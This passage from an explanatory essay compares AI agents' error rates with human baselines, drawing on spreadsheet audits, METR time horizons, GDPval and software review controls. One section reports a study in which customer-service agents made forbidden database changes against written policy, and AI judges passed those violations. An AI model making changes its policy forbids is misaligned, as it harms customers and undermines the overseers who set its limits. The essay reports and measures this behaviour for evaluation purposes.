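Other audits found fewer errors. The seven field audits in *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, though the more recent ones found errors in at least 86%. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets, depending on the definition of an error. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors spent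 an average of only 3.25 hours on each of these 50 spreadsheets and may have missed errors that a program can't find. This objection is serious because reviewers in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants found, on average, only 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet.

Most errors also do less damage than the rates suggest. *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016) reports that Powell and colleagues found 381 possible errors in 25 spreadsheets. The spreadsheets' builders confirmed 117 of them, and 47 of those had no effect on any number. The largest of the other 70 changed a result by 100 million dollars. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that about 5% of spreadsheets have a "show stopper" error. An average error rate per cell is a poor guide to the chance of an error that serious.

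### The share of failures blamed on people

Figures for operations work often give the share of failures that involved human error. Human error plays a part in 74% of accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, and in half of those in commercial aviation. Companies similarly report the percentage of computer system outages that human error caused. These figures are not error rates, because they leave out all the times people did the work correctly.

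The share of outages caused by human error depends on how many outages have other causes, and it doesn't account for how much work people did. Suppose a company had ten outages in a year and seven began with an administrator's wrong command. Human error caused 70% of the outages whether the administrators typed 7,000 commands or 700,000. If better hardware then prevented the other three outages, the human share would rise to 100% even though the administrators were no more careless. An agent that caused half of a company's outages could therefore be much better or much worse than the administrators it replaced. To compare them, the company would have to log the commands of both.

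### Scoring an agent on the same work

Some of these measurements would work for an agent without much change, and others would not.

| Work | Human error rate | Where the rate comes from | Scoring an agent the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing from a form | 0.29% of values | Observed in clinical studies up to 2008 | Easy: compare each value with the form |
| Taking values from medical records | 6.57% of values | Observed in the same review | Possible if reviewers agree on what the record shows |
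| Building a spreadsheet | 3.9% of cells | Observed in laboratories | Possible with the same brief, though the agent may use a different number of cells |
| Formulas in working spreadsheets | 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells | Observed by inspectors | Needs equally thorough inspection |
| Changing a customer record in a hurry | 10.1% of changes | Calculated from expert ratings | Unsuitable: the ratings describe a person |

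Data entry is the best candidate for a human baseline because the task is defined, people repeat it thousands of times, and an observer can check every answer. A buyer could give an agent and some clerks the same forms and count the wrong values by the same rule. That would be better than relying on the 0.29% figure, which describes clinical staff on older systems. It would still not show how the agent handles a form that makes no sense, which an experienced clerk would probably phone someone about.

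In open-ended office work, opportunities for error can't be counted and there is no agreed right answer. A recent study of customer-service agents shows how much trouble this causes even when the rules are written down.

### Two readers and one policy

In tau2-bench, a test for AI agents, the agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. A written policy specifies which changes the agent may make, so it may have to refuse, for example, to cancel a reservation.

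Im (*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, 2026) ran 2,160 of these conversations with two OpenAI models from April 2025. Im and a product manager at the same company each labeled the same 120 conversations without seeing the other's labels, the benchmark's score or the name of the model. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with the policy.

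The two labellers then met, agreed to judge compliance by the state of things at the end of the conversation, and labelled all 120 again. Agreement rose to 74%, but both now answered "compliant" more often, and two people answering at random in those proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.32 in the first round and 0.31 in the second, so the clearer rule had not really improved their agreement beyond chance.

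This comparison involves only two people, and Im chose the 120 conversations partly for cases where automatic scores disagreed, so ordinary conversations may be easier to label. Even so, measuring an error rate requires deciding what counts as an error. In data entry, an entry can be checked against the form. Here, two careful readers of the same document often disagreed about what counted as an error. If a company used one reader to measure its staff and another to measure its agent, it could find a difference that came only from the readers.

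The study also reports an error rate that doesn't depend on human judgment. Without extra safeguards, the agents made a forbidden change to the database in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop. By Im's definition, this error can happen only in tasks where the correct response is to change nothing, and the shop had few of those. A human error probability would count only those tasks, so it would be higher for both companies. The airline tasks were also designed to tempt the agent into breaking the rules, and no human staff attempted them, so these figures don't show whether the agents did better or worse than an airline's employees would have done.

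Companies that deploy agents often use another AI model to judge the transcripts, which adds a further source of error. The human labellers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in their sample, and Im's standard judge passed all of them. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the labellers had found entirely correct. A simple rule that flagged any change where none should have occurred caught all 11 and wrongly failed two of the 55, but someone had to specify in advance which tasks called for a change.

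### What makes an agent more likely to fail

Several of SPAR-H's eight factors have no obvious counterpart in an agent. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and six months on the job don't improve a model that doesn't learn from them. A tight limit on time or computing could make an agent skip checks, but there is no reason to expect this to multiply its error rate by 10. Unclear procedures and poor information probably affect agents' error rates, but by unknown amounts.

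For example, one of Im's safeguards was a second model that checked each proposed change, but its software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the status of a customer's order began at character 950, so the checker could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. Under SPAR-H, the same problem in a control room would count as missing instrumentation. Overall, the safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

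The type of task affected the rate of forbidden changes far more than the choice of model did. The larger model made forbidden changes in 18.0% of airline conversations and the smaller one in 20.7%, while both made them in 0.8% of shop conversations. HEART also starts with a nominal error rate for each type of task, and researchers could build a similar table for agents by running them many times on each type and changing one condition at a time. They would need to update the table for each new model, whereas Swain and Guttmann's figures describe people, who have changed little since 1983.

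Most work that combines human reliability analysis with AI uses AI to improve estimates of human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025), for example, describes using AI to update these estimates as an operator's workload changes. Some engineers now apply reliability calculations to agents, but they tend to leave out THERP's allowance for dependence between errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that separate runs of a model make independent errors, so that if one run fails with probability *p*, two runs both fail with probability *p*².

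Results from Im's judge suggest that the assumption of independent errors can be badly wrong. The judge assessed each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own score on only 56.2% of conversations. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every conversation, its two verdicts would have matched only about half the time. A model that gets a case wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The assumption may hold better for the small, well-defined actions covered in *The Six Sigma Agent*.

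Dependence also matters when a person checks an agent's work or an agent checks a person's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of hazards. Under THERP's high level of dependence, the AI system would miss (1 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 65%, of the hazards the person missed, so both would miss 13% of all hazards. If people and AI systems make different kinds of errors, as the paper predicts, the figure would be nearer 6%. A company can measure it by planting known errors in the work and counting how many both miss.

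## Which human should an AI agent be compared with?

A company that plants known errors in its work can compare an agent directly with its own staff. Public claims tend to be vaguer about who the humans are. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues noted in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that AI developers sometimes say a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Software and office work offer at least six candidates for the reference human, the person or group that supplies the human baseline.

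The average worker represents everyone who does the job, including trainees and skilled people on a bad day. The median qualified professional is the middle person among those who meet an entry requirement. Software developers don't need a licence, so whoever runs the comparison has to invent that requirement. A careful professional has ordinary skill and applies it every time, much like the careful and competent driver in British law. The best expert shows the limit of what people can do.

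Without an AI agent, a job might go to a senior developer or to a contractor who has never seen the code, or it might wait. The most realistic comparison is often a team with its usual checks, because companies seldom release one person's work without a review or a test.

### One agent against six reference humans

Suppose a company picks 100 past requests for changes to its billing program. The agent and each person it might be compared with attempt all 100, and reviewers who don't know who wrote a change decide whether it is correct. The agent gets 82 right. All the scores in this example are invented.

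| Reference human | Correct changes out of 100 | The agent, with 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor new to the code, who would otherwise do the job | 70 | Better |
| Average worker | 74 | Better |
| Median qualified professional | 80 | Slightly better |
| Careful professional | 90 | Worse |
| Median professional plus a reviewer | 94 | Worse |
| Best expert | 97 | Worse |

A seller could truthfully say that the agent outperforms the median professional, while a critic could point out, just as truthfully, that it makes nearly twice as many errors as a careful professional and three times as many as an ordinary developer whose work is reviewed.

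A hundred tasks is also a small sample. If the scores are independent, chance alone could produce differences of roughly ten points between them, so the agent clearly differs only from the contractor, the reviewed developer and the best expert. The company couldn't tell from this test whether its agent was closer to an average worker or a careful one.

Comparing the agent with the reviewed developer favors the developer, because the agent worked alone. The reviewer caught 14 of the median professional's 20 errors, or 70%. If the same reviewer caught 70% of the agent's 18 errors, the agent's score would rise to about 95 and match the team's. If the agent's errors looked more plausible and the reviewer caught only half, its score would be 91. A seller can favor the agent instead by testing it with all its automatic checks against a developer who has none.

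### The conditions of the test

The same person can score very differently under different conditions. METR's work is a good example because METR explains its choices in detail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

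METR pays people to do the same tasks as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR is therefore comparing agents with capable professionals, who are well above the average worker.

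METR's contractors don't know the codebase. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its timings probably overestimate how long an expert with the usual background knowledge would need. An experienced employee might therefore finish a "two-hour task" in much less than two hours. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster than its contractors.

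Time limits and pay affect how hard people try. METR asks people to finish as quickly as possible, which may discourage the extra checks they would make at work. McCaslin and colleagues warn that too little time, poor tools or weak incentives can make a human baseline artificially low. They are concerned with tests of whether AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, where a low baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a sales claim, a low baseline makes the product look better than it is.

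Retries can help an agent a great deal, since it can attempt a task many times at little cost, but its attempts aren't independent. If they were, an agent that succeeds half the time would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) of at least one success in six attempts. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, six attempts would produce at least one success on at most about two thirds of the tasks. Somebody would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

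The human baseline also depends on how failed attempts are counted. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times and leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4, or 2.9 hours. Counting the two who gave up as eight hours each raises the mean to 4.3 hours, which is still too low because they hadn't finished.

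Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which also shortens an agent's measured time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, recalculated METR's results and found that accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data is therefore much better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of which human an agent equals.

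### Why a 50% time horizon is not an error rate

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so agents with one-hour and forty-hour horizons have the same failure rate at their own horizons. A buyer wants to know how often the agent will fail on the buyer's own tasks, but the horizon alone isn't enough to determine that.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the time a human needs for the task doubles. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and its odds halve with each doubling. Its odds of success are then 16 divided by the task's length in hours. On a four-hour task the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on a one-hour task they are 16 to 1, or 94%. The agent reaches 98% only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. A seller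 could accurately advertise a 16-hour horizon to a company that needs 99% reliability, even though the company could use the agent only for tasks of up to about 10 minutes.

Even those figures would be guesses, because the curve is least reliable at its ends. METR says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially when failure has serious consequences and the results are hard to check. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the test's tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

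The human baseline has no error rate either. In the example with five people, only one had finished after 2.9 hours, the "typical" time. An agent with a 50% chance of success would beat those people if everybody had to stop then. If everybody had eight hours, three of the five would succeed, and the agent would be slightly behind.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The type of work matters even more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and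 operating a screen, partly because the models of the time were poor at interpreting images. A clerical agent that works through a web browser may do far worse than a software time horizon suggests.

The figures for individual models were already imprecise when time horizons were short. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The longest tasks also had the weakest human baselines. METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

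METR added much longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR also tried tasks that need judgment, such as designing new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful. This compares models with the researchers who would otherwise design the tests, which is a harder standard than a contractor's completion time.

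### Documents by professionals and projects by freelancers

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, compares an agent's finished work with a professional's. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy, and include legal briefs, engineering plans and nursing care plans. Professionals with an average of about 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed each one. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which.

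"Human level" in GDPval means that graders prefer the AI's version to the human's or rate the two equal. At launch, the best model achieved this in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

GDPval compares an agent with an experienced professional, but each comparison uses only one sample of the professional's work. Graders also record which work they prefer, not what errors it contains. Suppose they rate an agent's documents as good as or better than the professional's in 83 cases and worse in 17. The 17 might just have clumsy formatting, or one of them might contain a clause that loses a client's lawsuit. The original GDPval tasks also supplied all the instructions and files, so they didn't test finding out what the client wanted, and neither side could revise its work after feedback.

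The Remote Labor Index, which the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI agents on paid freelance work. Its 240 projects, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analysis, came from people who sell their services online. Evaluators compared the AI's result with the freelancer's own and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as commissioned work. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

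GDPval and the index appeared within weeks of each other and tested agents of about the same generation, yet GDPval gave a result near 50% and the index gave 2.5%. Much of the gap must come from the tasks, since many freelance projects involved video, 3D models or other files that models then handled badly. The definitions of success also differ, because an agent can match a professional's document and still fall short of what a client would pay for. The index also compares agents only with freelancers who succeeded, since it includes only work that clients had paid for and leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or whose clients asked for their money back. Its result is more than a year old, so it is poor evidence about current agents.

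An employer can compare agents more directly with the people who would otherwise do the work by trying them on its own tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's "employee standard" on tasks from its own work, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The comparison is with Epoch's own employees, who would otherwise do these tasks. But the result depends on one employer's tasks and expectations, and a company with weaker staff or simpler work might find that agents meet its standard.

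### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

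The only human comparison in this measurement is an estimate of how long a person would need. It doesn't include how often a researcher would have succeeded in two to four hours, and researchers certainly abandon some tasks or get them wrong. So the 46% success rate can't support a claim that agents are half as good as OpenAI's staff, or any other ratio. Staff also chose which tasks to give to agents. If researchers learned between March and October which tasks suit an agent, the success rate would have risen even without better models, though this probably doesn't fully explain a doubling in seven months.

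OpenAI's hours aren't comparable with METR's either. METR's contractors are new to the code they work on, while an OpenAI researcher knows their own code well and is the sort of engineer METR expects to be faster. A job that takes two hours at OpenAI might take a METR contractor most of a day.

The average also hides large differences between types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring the training of models and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who relied on the 46% average would be too cautious about using the agent for monitoring and would trust it too much to write that code.

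Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Those hours are the agent's working time, whereas the November bands use a person's working time. Readers could easily take "four to eight hours" in the two announcements for the same measure.

### Checklists and rival proposals

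Several research groups have proposed better ways to choose and describe reference humans. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*, reviewed 115 published baselines against a checklist covering how researchers design a comparison, recruit people, run the test, analyse the results and report them. They found that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. Common problems include using samples too small to give a stable score and, to save money, giving people a shortened version of the model's test.

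STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, turns similar concerns into a checklist. A report must state how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and which resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators recruited and motivated people, give a measure of uncertainty, and say how the human test differed from the AI's. If there was no human baseline, the report must explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds agreed by a panel of experts. STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but little in these requirements is specific to that field.

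A seller could satisfy every item on a reporting checklist with a well-documented sample of trainees, so a checklist doesn't ensure that an AI agent is compared with the right human. Full reporting still helps, because the buyer would know that the humans were trainees. Most reporting is far from complete. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published AI test results. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, they found that only one organisation had reported a score, so nobody can check it against another organisation's.

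Researchers propose different reference humans because their purposes differ. McCaslin and colleagues think human experts will often be the most informative comparison for dangerous capabilities, since matching an expert is a common threshold for concern. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The framework divides those abilities into ten, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and gives an AI system a percentile for each, meaning the share of the sample it outperforms. People and AI systems would get the same instructions and the same access to tools.

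Comparing an AI system with adults in general suits a question about general intelligence, but it would be misleading for a job. Few adults can program, so a system might outperform 99% of them at repairing a billing program and still be worse than almost every professional developer. Burnell and colleagues don't propose using their profiles to judge whether a system can do a job, and say that tests of real workflows are still essential before deployment.

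Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing a lone AI against a lone human pushes developers towards replacing people, and rewards confident answers over useful habits such as asking questions or admitting uncertainty. They would instead measure how well a person and an AI work together, including how much the person learns and whether they rely on the AI appropriately. One study they cite found that making an AI more accurate when it works alone can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

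They would keep tests of AI alone, which they consider essential for self-driving cars, for example. They suggest starting with these cheap tests, then running trials with simulated users, and trials with real people for systems close to release. Cost is a serious obstacle, and they admit that simulated users probably miss fatigue, bias and much of the variety of real people.

If a company plans to have developers supervise an agent, the team's error rate is the right measure, because that is the rate the company will get. If it plans to remove the supervisor, it needs to know how the agent performs alone, since a good team result may not show how many errors the person caught.

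### Developers who already work with AI

Most developers now use AI. About 90% of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey used it at work, and agents have spread quickly since. What a human developer does therefore changes from year to year, so evaluators have to choose between a human baseline fixed at one point in time and one they keep up to date.

A frozen baseline records how a group performed at a stated time with stated tools, such as developers working without AI in 2022. It lets researchers compare agents from different years with the same human results. McCaslin and colleagues recommend human comparisons partly because they are "more static" than comparisons with the latest models. That holds only if the people can't use those models. In the sample wording McCaslin and colleagues provide for evaluators, participants may use the internet but not AI assistance.

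A fixed human baseline goes out of date, and researchers may be unable to measure it again. METR had this problem in early 2026 with a trial that compared developers' speed with and without AI. Many developers didn't want to give up AI even for paid tasks, and some held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. The people and tasks left in such a trial are no longer typical. Developers who seldom work without AI may also get worse at it, and a new "no AI" baseline would then measure people doing unfamiliar work.

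A current baseline measures people as they work now, with whatever AI they normally use. This matches a buyer's choice between an agent alone and a developer who has an agent. But the baseline becomes less informative as people rely more on AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers working unaided get 5% of changes wrong and an agent alone gets 8% wrong. A developer who uses the agent and checks everything gets 4% wrong, and one who accepts whatever it writes gets 8% wrong. Compared with that last developer, the agent has reached human level, even though it has not improved and both make more errors than a developer working unaided.

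Self-driving cars raise a milder version of the same question. Swiss Re compared Waymo with drivers of the newest cars, which is a tougher test than comparing it with the average driver. Automatic emergency braking makes human drivers safer, but uncritical use of an agent could make developers worse and so lower the standard that the agent has to meet.

Evaluators can report both baselines, developers working without agents and developers working with them, if they measure both. A company that recorded its failure rate before introducing agents has a baseline for its own people on its own system, which no later study can recreate. Comparing that baseline with the current rate, with AI in use, shows whether the team has improved. Removing the developer from some low-risk changes would show how much the developer was contributing.

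### The likely replacement or a higher bar

An agent should arguably be compared with the person who would otherwise do the job, because the buyer has to choose among the options available. If a small charity's bookkeeping depends on a volunteer who gets one entry in twenty wrong, an agent that gets one in forty wrong is an improvement, even if a good accountant would do far better. If the charity rejects the agent because it isn't as good as the accountant, it is left with the volunteer. The same reasoning supports allowing a robotaxi on the road once it is safer than the average driver, which is one of the three standards the Law Commissions considered for self-driving cars.

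One argument for a higher bar is that people harmed by software errors, such as customers who receive a wrong bill, haven't agreed to the cheapest available developer. A company that has always employed careless people also shouldn't get an easier test for its agent. Agents can also repeat the same error across companies, so a thousand companies using one model may all get the same kind of tax rule wrong.

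Because an agent's work is cheap, a company may also make more changes, and total failures can rise even if the failure rate falls. If developers make 1,000 changes a year and 5% fail, the company has 50 failures. If an agent replaces them and makes 10,000 changes, of which 4% fail, the company has 400, so its customers face eight times as many failures. This may be worthwhile if the extra changes are valuable and the failures minor, but comparing the agent's failure rate with the developers' doesn't settle that.

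A higher bar is hard to measure because nobody has a failure rate for careful developers, just as nobody has a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. An employer could get around this as the Dutch vehicle authority did, by using real people as the reference. For a billing program, these could be the developers whom the company already trusts to change it without a second approval. Their past changes are in the repository, so the company can count how many failed.

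An agent seems best compared with the person who would probably do the work otherwise when the buyer would bear the harm from a failure and could undo it, as with an internal report or a test script. For a change that could overcharge thousands of customers, it is fairer to compare the agent with a trusted developer whose work gets the usual review, and doing better than the available contractor isn't enough.

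## What do organisations rely on in place of a licence?

An employer can't look up whether a new developer is competent, so most software companies trust a process more than they trust any person in it. The process consists of organisational controls, which are rules or mechanisms that limit or check work no matter who does it. Code review is one of several such checks between a developer and a company's customers. A bank may interview a developer for two days and still not let them change the live system alone, and the same rule applies to a colleague who has worked there for twenty years.

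### One change on its way to customers

Suppose a developer changes a billing program so that customers who cancel mid-month pay only for the days they used. The change has four faults.

The developer opens a pull request, and a server runs the program's automated tests. An old test catches the first fault, a crash when someone cancels on the day they signed up. Automated testing is good at catching such faults because a computer can repeat thousands of tests after every change. But tests check only what somebody thought to write down. The developer has also misread the request as saying that annual customers should pay by the day too. The code and the developer's new test both follow this misreading, so the test passes.

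Next, a colleague reviews the code and notices the second fault, a date calculation that the developer has rewritten although it already exists elsewhere in the program. The colleague asks the developer to use the existing one. The duplicate would have done no harm that day, but somebody would later have corrected one copy and forgotten the other. The colleague misses the mistake about annual customers, because the rule is in a contract that neither of them has read.

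Separation of duties means that nobody can release a change to customers alone. Developers can't approve their own pull requests, and in some companies can't release them either. This guards against fraud more than mistakes. A developer who wants to divert a cent from every bill needs an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer, but the control does little to catch an honest mistake when the developer and reviewer share the same misunderstanding.

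Restricted access limits the damage from a slip. If a developer's account has no rights over the live database, a delete command meant for a test copy fails when the developer types it in the wrong window. But somebody must hold those rights for emergencies, and people tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs.

The company then releases the change in stages, starting with 1% of customers. The third fault makes the billing page very slow with real amounts of data. The slowdown shows up within minutes, and an engineer rolls the program back to the previous version. A staged release is less useful against rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in a thousand and the first stage covers 500 people, the chance that at least one of them encounters it is only 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

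Once the developer has fixed the slow page, the change goes out to everybody with the annual-customer fault still in it. The program runs smoothly and sends wrong bills until customers complain three weeks later. A rollback restores the old code in minutes, but the wrong bills have already gone out.

The last control is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure for a whole service. If a company promises that its billing page will work 99.9% of the time, the budget is 0.1% of each month, or about 43 minutes in thirty days. When outages have used that up, the team releases only repairs until the service is back within its target. Google's operations engineers made the idea popular. It is the nearest thing in ordinary software work to an accepted error rate, but it applies to a service, and each company chooses its own number. The wrong bills in this example use none of the budget, because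 the page loaded every time.

### How many faults the checks remove

McConnell's handbook *Code Complete*, the source of the industry averages for delivered errors, also gives typical removal rates for different checks. An informal code review finds about 25% of the defects present, tests of individual units 30%, tests of units working together 35%, and tests of the whole system 40%. If a program with 100 defects goes through all four in that order, 75 are left after the review, then about 53, 34 and 20 after the successive tests, so the four checks together remove about 80%.

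A formal inspection finds about 60% of defects, according to the same handbook. Michael Fagan described this procedure at IBM in 1976, and it includes preparation, a meeting and a follow-up. Replacing the informal review with an inspection would leave about 11 defects instead of 20. Few companies use inspections, because they take much more time than having a colleague comment on a pull request.

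The figures are old, some from the 1980s, and multiplying them assumes that each check finds its usual share of the faults left by the earlier ones. In practice the checks tend to miss the same faults, as both the test and the reviewer did with the annual customers, so the true total is probably worse.

Newer research has found weaknesses in code review. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects reviewers catch are not the functional faults that tests look for. Review is therefore a useful complement to testing, but only about a quarter of the defects it finds would make the program do the wrong thing. Reviewers also pay less attention to the later parts of a change and review large changes less effectively.

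*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that found 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved. This figure doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers caught. Researchers at Microsoft concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep faults in logic, and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. *The End of Code Review* (2026) uses this evidence to argue that coding agents can replace human inspection. The evidence shows that a reviewer's approval is a weak guarantee, but the argument holds only if agents are better than human reviewers at finding deep faults.

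### Where the process is compulsory

In ordinary companies, auditors are the main outsiders who check the process. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and the larger ones must have an outside auditor examine those controls too. A billing program feeds the accounts, so the auditor looks at who can change it. Companies that sell online services also commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines their security controls and, if the company chooses, controls over matters such as availability and privacy. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many business customers won't buy without one.

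If an auditor picks 25 changes to the billing program and finds one that nobody approved, the audit's 4% error rate measures only missing approvals. A change that overcharged ten thousand customers would still pass if a second person had approved it.

Safety-critical industries ask for much more. Aviation regulators accept compliance with the DO-178C standard as evidence that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Engineers first assess how serious the effects of a software failure could be, which determines the software's level and how many objectives its maker must meet. An objective might be to show that every requirement has a test. For some objectives, the checker must be independent of whoever did the work.

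| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision tested both ways |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew or some injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement run |
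| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The last column shows a substantial difference between levels. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are turning or the pilot has pressed an override. The programmer has typed "and" instead of "or", so the program requires both. At Level C, one test with all three conditions true runs every statement, and the faulty program passes. Level B adds a test in which reverse thrust should not be allowed, such as one with all three conditions false, and the program passes again. Level A requires tests showing that changing each condition on its own can change the result. That takes four of the eight possible combinations, including one with the aircraft on the ground, the wheels turning and no override. The program doesn't allow reverse thrust in that case,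 so the test exposes the fault.

DO-178C certifies software, not programmers, and it states that meeting one of its levels doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Safety engineers therefore can't use the level in their calculations as they would use the failure rate of a pump. Level A software has had more checking than Level C software and is expected to fail less often, but the standard gives no figure for the difference.

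The process also depends on people judging severity correctly at the start. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the plane's nose down, as "major" in ordinary flight, two levels below "catastrophic". MCAS then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, even though its code met the specification.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. A safety function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at the lowest level, and fewer than one in 100 million at the highest. Engineers can calculate these rates for hardware that wears out or fails at random. For software, the standard instead lists techniques, and recommends more of them, more strongly, as the level rises. It comes closest to a rule about people in requiring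 a company to make sure that everyone with safety duties is competent, and to document this. But the company decides what competence means, and nobody has to measure how often its engineers make mistakes.

### Who reviews what agents write

These controls were designed for people, who write a limited amount of code, make mistakes that other people recognise, and can lose their jobs. Review is the easiest control to study when agents write the code, because open-source projects keep public records of it.

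*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects had no recorded review by a human or an AI system. Another 22.7% had only AI reviewers, bringing the share with no recorded human involvement to 84.0%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who measured how often merged changes needed repair, cite the 61.4% as the share with no recorded human review, which leaves out the pull requests reviewed only by AI.

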